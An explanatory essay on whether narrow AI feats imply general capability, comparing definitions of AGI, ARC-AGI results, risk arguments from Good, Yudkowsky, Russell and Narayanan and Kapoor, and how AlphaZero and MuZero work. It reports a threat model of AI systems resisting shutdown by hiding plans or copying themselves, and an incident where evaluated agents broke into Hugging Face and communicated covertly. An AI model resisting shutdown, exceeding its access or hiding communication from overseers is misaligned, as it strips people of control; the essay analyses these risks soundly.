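# Narrow AI feats, general capability and the size of AI risk

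## Narrow systems, general capability and the argument about risk

The chess program Stockfish plays better than any human but can do nothing else. A large language model of 2026, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes software, proves theorems and answers medical questions without being rebuilt for each task. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, and beat the video game Pokémon FireRed. *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (2025) notes that several language models have outscored practising clinicians in examinations across various specialities, countries and languages.

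A feat here means an impressive result on one task or in one field. People disagree about how much we can infer from a feat about what else a system can do, and about how worried anyone should be. Some of that disagreement is about what words mean, and a few definitions resolve it.

A narrow system is built or trained for one kind of task and cannot do others. A system with general capability can do many different tasks well, including new ones, without being rebuilt for each. AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, part of a 2021 report from a Stanford study, classed every leading AI application of the time as narrow. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (2021) observed that such systems were often superhuman at a well-defined task but of little use in emergencies and other situations with few rules. Transfer happens when skill gained on one task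 improves performance on another. For example, knowing Latin helps a person learn Italian faster, but the chess program Stockfish cannot use its skill at chess to play draughts.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Many benchmarks consist of checkable tasks, whose results a person or a program can quickly mark right or wrong. A chess game is checkable, as is code that must pass a set of tests, but a ten-year business plan is not. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a command line. *MechReasoner* (2026), a paper on physical reasoning, applies the description only to models that choose actions towards a goal, update their decisions from what they observe, and then continue, revise or stop, so one call to a calculator does not make a model an agent.

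Language models have broad abilities because of how developers train them. In the first stage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment at each point in an enormous body of text, and a training program adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the actual next fragment more probable. Texts on chemistry, tax law and chess all shape the same numbers. Developers then usually train the model on examples of good answers so that it follows instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task many times, and the program adjusts it to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. This is easiest for tasks such as mathematics problems and coding exercises, because a computer can mark millions of attempts without human help. For example, *MechReasoner* records that the developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 started with a text-trained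 base model, trained it on some starter examples and then applied reinforcement learning.

### Three definitions of generality

Researchers often call a system with human-level general capability an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, later a founder of Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Researchers have never agreed on a test for AGI.

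"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, classifies systems by performance, meaning how well they do a task compared with people, and by generality, meaning the range of tasks on which they reach a given level of performance. An Emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A Competent one reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, an Expert one the 90th and an Exceptional one the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everybody. Each level has a narrow and a general version. The paper rates Stockfish as Superhuman Narrow and Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as Exceptional Narrow. It rates ChatGPT, as of September 2023, as "Emerging AGI". ChatGPT could write short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but a system must reach a level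 on most tasks to get that general rating, and ChatGPT was below Competent on most of them.

Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks count or how many a system must pass. They expect the required share to be very high, though probably below 100%, and they propose no benchmark. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that the grid treats generality as all or nothing, and they propose five levels of generality instead.

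A model's measured generality depends on the choice of tasks. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) define generality as the average of f(t) over tasks drawn from Q, where f(t) is the model's score on task t, between 0 and 1, and Q is the mix of tasks the model faces. Stockfish scores close to 1 if Q is all chess, but 0 if Q is office work. The average also doesn't show which tasks a system fails, so two systems can have the same average although one fails only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest. Uneven capability, which many researchers call jaggedness, means being strong at some tasks but weak at others that people find no harder.

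The second approach shows that unevenness in a profile of scores for separate abilities. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require an AGI to at least match a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. They take their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of statistical work on test results. Each ability contributes at most ten percentage points to the total score, however well a system performs on it.

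| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are now old, but the pattern of scores is still instructive. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. The scheme does not measure physical skills, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer it as a forecast of which jobs AI could take over.

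Google DeepMind researchers, including Morris, have since proposed a profile too. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) has its own list of ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). The researchers would test each system on private tasks and compare it with a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, reporting the share of them it outperforms on each faculty. They argue that a system below the median on even one faculty is likely to struggle in some real-world settings.

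François Chollet, then a Google researcher, had rejected counting skills as a measure of intelligence some years earlier. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) starts from the fact that nobody is born knowing chess. A person who plays it well must have learned it, using an ability that could have learned much else. This inference fails for machines because their developers can "buy" the skill, either by building in the knowledge, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or by supplying practically unlimited practice. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores a suitable response to every situation in its data and responds to a new situation as it would to the nearest stored one. With enough data, such a table could master any video game, but it would be useless at anything else.

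Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills over some range of tasks. The measure accounts for the system's built-in knowledge, how much experience it needed, and how different the tasks are from anything it has encountered. If two systems have the same built-in knowledge and amount of practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. On this view, no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless that task is learning many new tasks.

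Chollet also devised ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks in this spirit. The latest places an agent in small games without telling it the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out the scoring rule, which divides a human baseline number of actions by the number the agent takes and squares the result. If the human needed 10 actions to finish a level and the agent needed 100, the agent scores (10/100)², or 1%.

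### One system, several verdicts

Stockfish is easy to classify as narrow. It is at the top of the performance scale in the Morris grid, but it would score close to zero on the Hendrycks profile and cannot learn any new task.

Language models can also do well on some tests and badly on others. In July 2026, GPT-5.6, the model that solved the cycle double cover conjecture, scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of the puzzle sets, and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, according to *Results*, the score list of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks. OpenAI then tripled the model's ARC-AGI-3 score by changing two settings. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning as it played, and the other condensed its long history.

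By September the best models had closed the gap, though how completely depended on the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's own harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November, again with a special set-up from the provider (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Some smaller models still show the gap. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1 in October and 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3.

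So it matters whether a score belongs to the model alone or to the model plus its harness, the software around it. Burnell and colleagues would rate the whole system, since that is what people use. They accept the awkward result that a model then seems cleverer when someone improves its harness, as a person might with a calculator. It is also unclear how much a perfect score proves. Chollet regards solving ARC as a necessary step towards AGI, not AGI itself, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. Dhar and colleagues are more sceptical of such tests. When they compared models, higher ARC scores did not reliably go with higher ratings from human users.

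People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived or is far off may simply be using different definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, for example, that the systems tested in 2025 do not meet the Hendrycks definition, because it requires parity with a well-educated adult across the whole profile of abilities and the systems' profiles are uneven.

### The reassuring argument

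Many people hear about an AI feat and see no cause for alarm. They rarely spell out the reasoning in full, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Feats do not add up to general capability.
2. Progress is steady, so there will be warning before a dangerous system arrives.
3. People can switch off a system that becomes dangerous.
4. So the threat from AI is small.

The claim about feats means something different under each definition of generality. On the Morris grid, enough feats across enough tasks amount to general capability, so the question is how wide a range of tasks they cover. On the Hendrycks profile, further feats in mathematics do not raise a score of zero in memory. For Chollet, even a very long list of feats does not settle whether a system is general unless we know how much built-in knowledge and practice went into each.

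Progress can be called steady only on some scale, such as the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Steady progress gives useful warning only if somebody is watching that scale and there is time to act between the warning sign and the danger. The claim that people can switch a system off requires that the system not prevent them from stopping it, and that they be able and willing to stop it in time, even when they have come to depend on it.

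The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that only a generally capable system could do very great harm. Without that premise, the claim about feats has no bearing on danger. Some writers deny it. *Trust and Cooperation* (2022) attributes the existential threat to "super-power" rather than superintelligence, because an AI well below human intelligence would be a threat if someone put it in control of a sufficiently destructive source of power. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) describes three routes from AI to global catastrophe. In one, people use AI to wage more powerful warfare, or AI contributes to military escalation. In another, AI advances risky sciences faster than people can understand or govern them. Only the third, loss of control over an AGI, requires a general system.

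The conclusion does not need every premise. A switch that stopped every dangerous system in time would be enough by itself, whatever AI could do and however suddenly it learned to do it. If the switch is less reliable than that, the conclusion depends on the other premises together. The claim about feats and the unstated premise imply that the threat is small today. If progress is also steady, the threat will stay small, provided that people act on the warning.

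If narrow feats do add up to general capability and the rest of the argument holds, then generally capable systems are here or close, the warning period has already begun, and the threat stays small only because people can still switch the systems off. If instead progress is not steady, today's systems are as limited as the argument says, but a general one could appear with little notice. Keeping the threat small would again depend on people being able to switch the system off, and they would need to have the means ready beforehand.

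If people cannot switch a system off, the warning is still useful, but only for decisions they make before the system is running, such as whether to build it and what to connect it to. The threat is small for now and will stay small only if they make those decisions well.

If a narrow system can do great harm, the claim about feats may be true but irrelevant to the risk. If progress is steady, people might still notice a particular dangerous ability developing, and an off switch might still stop the system that has it. The switch would help less if the person who controls it wants to cause the harm.

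## Three views of what AI feats say about danger

People who study AI disagree about which premises of the reassuring argument to accept. Some think we overestimate AI's general capability when we judge it by feats, so the danger is much further off than it looks. Others think general capability is arriving now and will bring danger. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, think the danger depends less on what AI systems can do than on the power and access people give them.

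### Feats mislead

In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, a simple forerunner of today's neural networks. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. Two years later Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes how such hopes were repeatedly disappointed, which led to cuts in research funding. In the 1980s, for example, companies invested in expert systems, which applied rules written by human specialists. The systems failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists relied on common sense without noticing and so left it out of the rules.

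Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, blames part of this pattern on what Yehoshua Bar-Hillel named the first-step fallacy. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus defined it as the belief that every improvement in a program, however trivial, is progress along a single path that ends in AI. His brother Stuart, an engineer, said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

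A monkey climbing a tree gets nearer to the moon, and anyone who measured only its height would record steady gains. But it cannot climb higher than the tree, and people reached the moon with rockets, which were not developed from climbing. Deep Blue is a good example, since a better program of the same kind would still only have played chess. However, the comparison doesn't help us tell in advance which approaches to AI have such a limit. Dreyfus's own answer was that AI would keep running into the problem of common sense.

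One of the three other fallacies Mitchell lists is to assume that whatever people find hard is also hard for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. Moravec's explanation was that the senses and movement had evolved over a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top. We therefore overrate a feat such as winning at Go and overlook how much goes into walking down a crowded pavement.

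Another fallacy is to assume that a program has, or a test measures, the ability it is named after. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that programmers gave their code names such as UNDERSTAND and then believed the names. He advised them to call it G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anybody that it understood something. Mitchell sees people make the same mistake with benchmarks. When systems beat human scores on tests of "reading comprehension", journalists wrote headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But a system can score well on such a test by picking up statistical patterns in the questions, without comprehending what it reads.

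Mitchell's last fallacy is the idea that intelligence is all in the brain, separate from the body and the emotions. She uses it to argue against fears of AI like that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagines a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up the Earth's resources on them. Mitchell replies that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure rationality separate from the emotions and cultural biases that shape human thinking. Her evidence is about humans, so although it makes the paperclip system look unlike any mind we know, it doesn't show that nobody could build one.

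In a 2017 essay on mistakes in predicting AI, the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave a simpler account of why feats mislead us. He distinguished performance, which is doing one particular thing, from competence, the wider understanding we expect of anyone who can do it. We infer competence from performance because that nearly always works with people. If a stranger tells us a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, we can safely assume she knows roughly how far a frisbee flies and that nobody eats them. An image-captioning program of the time could produce the same caption but could not answer questions about either.

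The main reply to the sceptics starts from the fact that today's language models can answer questions about frisbees. In 2020 OpenAI researchers described GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They gave it new tasks in the prompt, often as a handful of worked examples followed by a fresh case, without changing any of the model's internal numbers. GPT-3 could translate, add three-digit numbers, unscramble words and use an invented word in a sentence after reading its definition, though nobody had built it for any of these tasks. So inferring other abilities from one feat, which was a mistake with chess programs, is sometimes reasonable with language models. A sceptic can answer that the training text probably contained many similar tasks, which is Chollet's objection to skill that developers get by adding training data.

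Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of AI, accepts that recent models are very good at coding but disputes what follows from that. In the spring of 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, put the longest time horizon at about 16 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus points out that this figure is for 50% success, and that there are no data for 95% or 99%. All the tasks involve software. He suspects that the techniques behind the gains work best on tasks whose answers can be checked, such as coding and mathematics, and that much of the improvement came from giving models tools such as code interpreters, not from making them larger.

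Marcus also rejects the assumption that the doubling will continue, which he calls the trillion pound baby fallacy. A baby that doubles its weight in four months won't keep doing so until it leaves for college. He saw no need to panic, but added "yet?" in brackets. He is more cautious than Dreyfus, because he claims only that success at software is poor evidence that current methods are about to produce general capability, not that they never can.

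### General capability is arriving, and danger with it

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for this view in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any person could. That machine could design one better still, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

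Whether this would be an explosion depends on how long each machine takes to design its successor. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... years, which stays under two years however many redesigns there are. If each redesign takes longer than the last, progress slows down.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, expects powerful AI fairly soon but takes the slower case seriously. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he notes that AIs doing research would still need computer chips for their experiments, and that the remaining problems get harder. One researcher told him that some work that took a year of a machine-learning PhD a decade ago now takes an afternoon, yet the field has advanced at a roughly constant pace. Wiblin thinks that a company that replaced its whole staff with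 AI might progress twice as fast, or ten or twenty times as fast, and that nobody knows which.

Another argument for this view is based on scaling and doesn't need machines that design machines. In 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers use more computing power to train it. The error is roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computing, so each tenfold increase in computing cuts the error by about 11%. Models with lower error have also turned out to have broader abilities, so people who accept the argument expect general capability to arrive as companies buy more chips, without any major new idea. However, the formula covers only the prediction error, so nobody can use it to work out which abilities will appear when.

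In October 2025, many people in the industry believed that AI agents would stay unreliable until models could keep learning after training or researchers made some other major advance. By December, programmers were handing whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5, although as far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made any such advance. The best explanation he has found is that scaling up data, computing and reinforcement learning made models less likely to go wrong at each step. Small gains in per-step reliability matter a lot in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes has about an even chance of finishing a 69-step task (0.99^69 ≈ 0.5). At 99.9% per step, it has about an even chance of finishing a 693-step task.

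If this view is right, people need to know when general capability is close. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, argues that no feat will ever make them agree that it is. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a 1968 experiment in which smoke began to fill a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned apathy. Yudkowsky thinks this is because people are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He argues that signs of approaching general AI will always be like the smoke, and that no sign will work like the alarm.

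Yudkowsky bases part of his case on past experts' failed forecasts. Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he supervised one. Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers are no better at forecasting. In one survey, their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. Other researchers in the survey, who were asked about every task instead of every occupation, gave 44 years. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of eminent researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One feat they named was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are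 puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Language models reached about 90% in 2019.

A feat is also ambiguous because it can mean either that AI is better than we thought or that the task was easier. Yudkowsky agrees with the sceptics about Deep Blue, and thinks its victory showed mostly that chess was easy. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best Go players, impressed him more because its designers had applied fairly general methods to a single game. None of this shows that AGI is near. He thinks things would feel much the same to us whether it was two years away or fifty, so continued disagreement among experts in 2026 is no evidence either way. His argument is, however, a reason not to wait until everyone accepts that the warning has come before starting to prepare.

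People who hold this view also think that more capable systems are harder to shut down. A system that is shut down will do worse at almost any goal, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown, and a more capable system has more ways to do so, such as hiding its plans or copying itself elsewhere. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, has written that if we give a machine the wrong objective and it is more intelligent than us, "we lose". On this reasoning, a feat of hacking or persuasion is a sign that a system would be harder to control, as well as a sign of capability.

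Several forecasters who take this view seriously shortened their timelines in 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that the longest time horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, and the model solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her forecast to over 100 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was noisy, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and she doubted that METR could create tasks long enough to check the new forecast.

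Wiblin brought his expectations forward by about a year. In January he would have been shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2027, but by July he found 2027 imaginable and 2028 plausible. He still saw a real chance of a slower path lasting into the mid-2030s. In May an OpenAI model had disproved a well-known conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart, but this didn't change Wiblin's forecast because he already expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics. He also quotes Paul Christiano, an AI researcher in the US government who was writing in a personal capacity. Christiano thought in March that existing trends were consistent with transformative AI in one to four years, and that no strong quantitative evidence remained against its coming soon.

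### Risk depends on power and access

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they don't think this requires drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

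In one view, described by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), "intelligence" is too vague a concept for reasoning about advanced AI and should be divided into capability and power. Capability is what a system can do, and power is its ability to change the world around it. A feat is evidence only of capability. A model that writes excellent software has little power in a chat window, where the user decides what to do with the code. If somebody gives the same model the passwords to a bank's payment system, it has a great deal of power, although its test scores are unchanged.

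The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws a similar distinction in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). He recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Somebody objected that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Much of these men's power comes from the offices they hold, however clever they are.

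Narayanan and Kapoor see a long chain of events between a new capability and its effect on society. Developers improve a model, companies build products on it, people learn to use the products, and eventually organisations and laws adapt. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that risks, like benefits, arise when people deploy AI and not when they develop it, which leaves many opportunities to intervene. Their answer to Good's argument is that many of the limits on a system, such as regulations and its permissions, lie outside it, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design.

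For similar reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor don't think safety depends on giving AI the right goals. They think people can control a system with familiar engineering methods, such as granting each program only the access it needs and monitoring what it does, and that this isn't particularly hard. To deal with misuse, they want defences outside the model. A model that drafts a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but the recipient's email filter may catch the fraud.

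Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the biggest effects of AI to take decades, because each step from invention to widespread use can only happen so fast. Electric motors did little for factory productivity for a long time, until owners redesigned whole buildings around them. They see the same slowness in the early use of AI. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

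Some of the evidence fits this claim badly. GPT-5 greatly increased the use of thinking models by switching between models automatically, so one product change removed what had looked like a habit that would be slow to change. Wiblin reports that the combined revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic rose at an annualised rate of 700% over six months of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that deployment is not diffusion, because the number of people with access to a tool doesn't show how much they use it or for what. This is a good reason to distrust user counts but a weaker reason to dismiss revenue, since businesses rarely spend tens of billions of dollars on tools they don't use.

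Narayanan and Kapoor's view of safety also assumes that people decide what access a system has. But in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found in its August report on the incident that supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. The incident supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on controls outside the model, but also suggests that such controls are harder to get right than they thought.

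Since the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor have kept the framework and become more interested in its main exception. In 2025 they wrote that AI was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, the process Good had imagined, and that they rarely discussed it because it could not overcome the outside limits. They conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement.

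By November Narayanan and Kapoor had founded a research organisation with the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani, and the first question on its agenda was how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they also see a growing gap between performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first test of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They mainly recommend resilience, meaning that society should be able to absorb harm from AI models that will be widely available whatever their developers do.

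Some of their opponents are now close to this position. In an Oxford lecture he published in *Import AI 458* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued that people can't treat AI as a normal technology if it advances as much as he expects. Narayanan might agree, if the advance came through recursive self-improvement, but still doubt that the advance will happen.

### Where the three views part

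The disagreements come down to at least five questions, and evidence could bear on all of them.

1. **Does skill at checkable tasks carry over to messy ones?** Marcus expects little carry-over, and people who trust in scaling expect a lot. Wiblin thinks that nobody outside the AI companies knows. He is watching a café in Stockholm where an AI system manages the staff and orders the supplies. Its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. If such a business began to compete successfully with human managers, he would conclude that AI was close to doing entire jobs.

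2. **Can a system do great harm without being general?** Marcus's calm about progress in software depends partly on the answer being no. For Narayanan and Kapoor the answer depends on what the system can reach and who is using it. Tests of specific dangerous capabilities would help to settle this, as would records of the harm that uneven systems have already done.

3. **Is progress steady, and does it speed up when AI does the research?** Good's argument predicts that it will speed up, unless shortages of chips or harder problems cancel the gain. Anthropic's internal capability index advanced by six months' worth of progress in three months with Mythos Preview. According to Wiblin, it then returned to its earlier pace, even though staff were using the model in their research. He warns that this is only two data points.

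4. **How quickly do people give AI systems power?** If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, organisations will grant access slowly even while capabilities grow fast. Counts of users can't test this. Better evidence would be how many systems can spend money, change records or operate equipment without a person's approval, and how fast that number is rising.

5. **Can people still stop a system as it becomes more capable?** Yudkowsky and Russell expect control to fail at some level of capability, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary safeguards to hold. One kind of evidence is how systems behave in tests when someone tries to shut them down. Another is how long a company or government would take to turn off a system that its daily work depends on.

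## What game-playing programs showed

Few tasks are as easy to check as a game, so games are a good place to start when asking whether skill at one task carries over to others. The argument about AI feats also began with games. Chess was the grand challenge for a generation of AI researchers, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), which introduced DeepMind's program AlphaZero.

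When a program wins at a game, its trained skill, its training method, and the hardware and investment behind it might each carry over to other work. The skill carries over if the finished program can also do other tasks, and the method does if developers can use it to build programs for other tasks. The hardware and investment carry over because a company can use the same chips and staff on its next project. Only transferable skill would make the winning program itself general, but the other two affect how soon the next feat arrives.

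### Deep Blue

Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, got nearly all its knowledge of chess from people. It shared most of the standard chess program design described by Silver and colleagues. In this design, experts choose the features of a position that matter, such as the pieces each side has left, the safety of the kings and the arrangement of the pawns, and give each one a weight. The program adds up the weighted features to score the position. It then looks ahead through a vast number of possible sequences of moves, assuming each player will choose their best move. To save time, it skips any branch that it can prove is worse than one it has already found.

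Hardly any of what went into Deep Blue was useful outside chess. A weight for pawn structure is useless in Go, and IBM had designed the machine's special chips to evaluate chess positions. Looking ahead did carry over. The best programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, searched in much the same way, but people had to supply the knowledge of shogi. Deep Blue's victory was therefore poor evidence about what machines could do next.

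### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

This approach did not work for Go, because nobody could write down good rules for judging a position. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, that knowledge had to come from machine learning. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started from databases of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero then applied a more general version of that method to chess, shogi and Go.

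AlphaZero has a neural network that takes in a position and produces two outputs. One is a probability p for each possible move, which is higher for more promising moves. The other is a value v for the position, between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win. The network starts with random internal numbers, so at first both outputs are worthless. Training repeats four steps:

1. **Search.** From the current position, the program tries out 800 continuations. At each point it favours moves that have a high p, have led to good positions so far and have not had many tries. When a continuation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program adds that estimate to the average for every move that led there.
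2. **Play.** The program makes a move, usually one of those it tried most often. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
3. **Score.** The rules of the game determine the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. **Adjust.** The program changes the network's internal numbers to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, where π is the share of the 800 tries that went to each move and the sum runs over all the moves.

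The first part of the formula is small when the network predicted the result well. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, this part is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second part is smallest when the network's probabilities match the shares from the search. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 10%, but the search spent 480 of its 800 tries on it because it kept leading to good positions. Training then pushes the 10% towards 60%. Next time, the search starts from a better guess and spends fewer tries on bad moves, so it produces a better target for the network to learn from.

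To learn chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. It then beat Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, in a 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It also won 90 of 100 games against the shogi champion program Elmo, and 60 of 100 Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero. It examined far fewer positions than its opponents did. In chess, it searched about 80,000 a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

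So the same method worked across games. DeepMind used the same settings for all three, apart from one that depends on how many legal moves a game usually has. It also generated the practice games on 5,000 of Google's AI chips, which, unlike Deep Blue's, were not specific to any game.

AlphaZero's skill at one game did not carry over to another. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the Go network could not take a chess position as input. It takes a stack of 19-by-19 grids, and its output covers 362 moves, one for each point on the board plus passing. The chess network takes 8-by-8 grids and covers 4,672 moves. AlphaZero was therefore a general method for making narrow systems. This was significant because it cut the work of mastering another board game from years of expert effort to less than two days of computing.

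### Why games are unlike most work

AlphaZero's method depends on conditions that games meet and most work does not. DeepMind gave the program the exact rules, which it used to work out the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score the result. It could also practise almost without limit. It played 44 million games in nine hours, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. Finally, every game ended in a clear win, loss or draw.

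A manager deciding whether to open a second shop, by contrast, has no rulebook for predicting how customers and competitors will respond. She can't open the shop a million times to see what happens, and a year later her colleagues may still disagree about whether it was a good idea.

DeepMind's next program, MuZero, didn't need to be given the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how it learns to predict what matters for planning. A network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called an internal state. For each imagined move, it produces a new internal state and predicts the points the move would earn, the value of the resulting position and the moves worth considering next. The program searches through these imagined states just as AlphaZero searches through real positions. The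 states don't need to hold enough information to redraw the screen, so the network can ignore anything that doesn't affect the result.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go. It also set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari video games, beating the previous best program on 42 of them. But it still needed a score and a huge amount of practice. Its best Atari results took 20 billion frames, more than ten years of continuous play. A version limited to 200 million frames, or about 39 days, had a median score of about 7 times human level, compared with 20 times for the version with more practice. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that the method does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

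The method has spread beyond games. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites work by Mandhane and colleagues, who applied MuZero to video compression. As in a game, a computer can measure the result and repeat the task endlessly. The same is true of computer-checked proofs and code with automatic tests. When a program wins at a game, the tasks programs are most likely to master next are those that share these conditions, even if they don't otherwise resemble games. We can infer much less from the win about the manager's decision.

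### A superhuman program with a simple weakness

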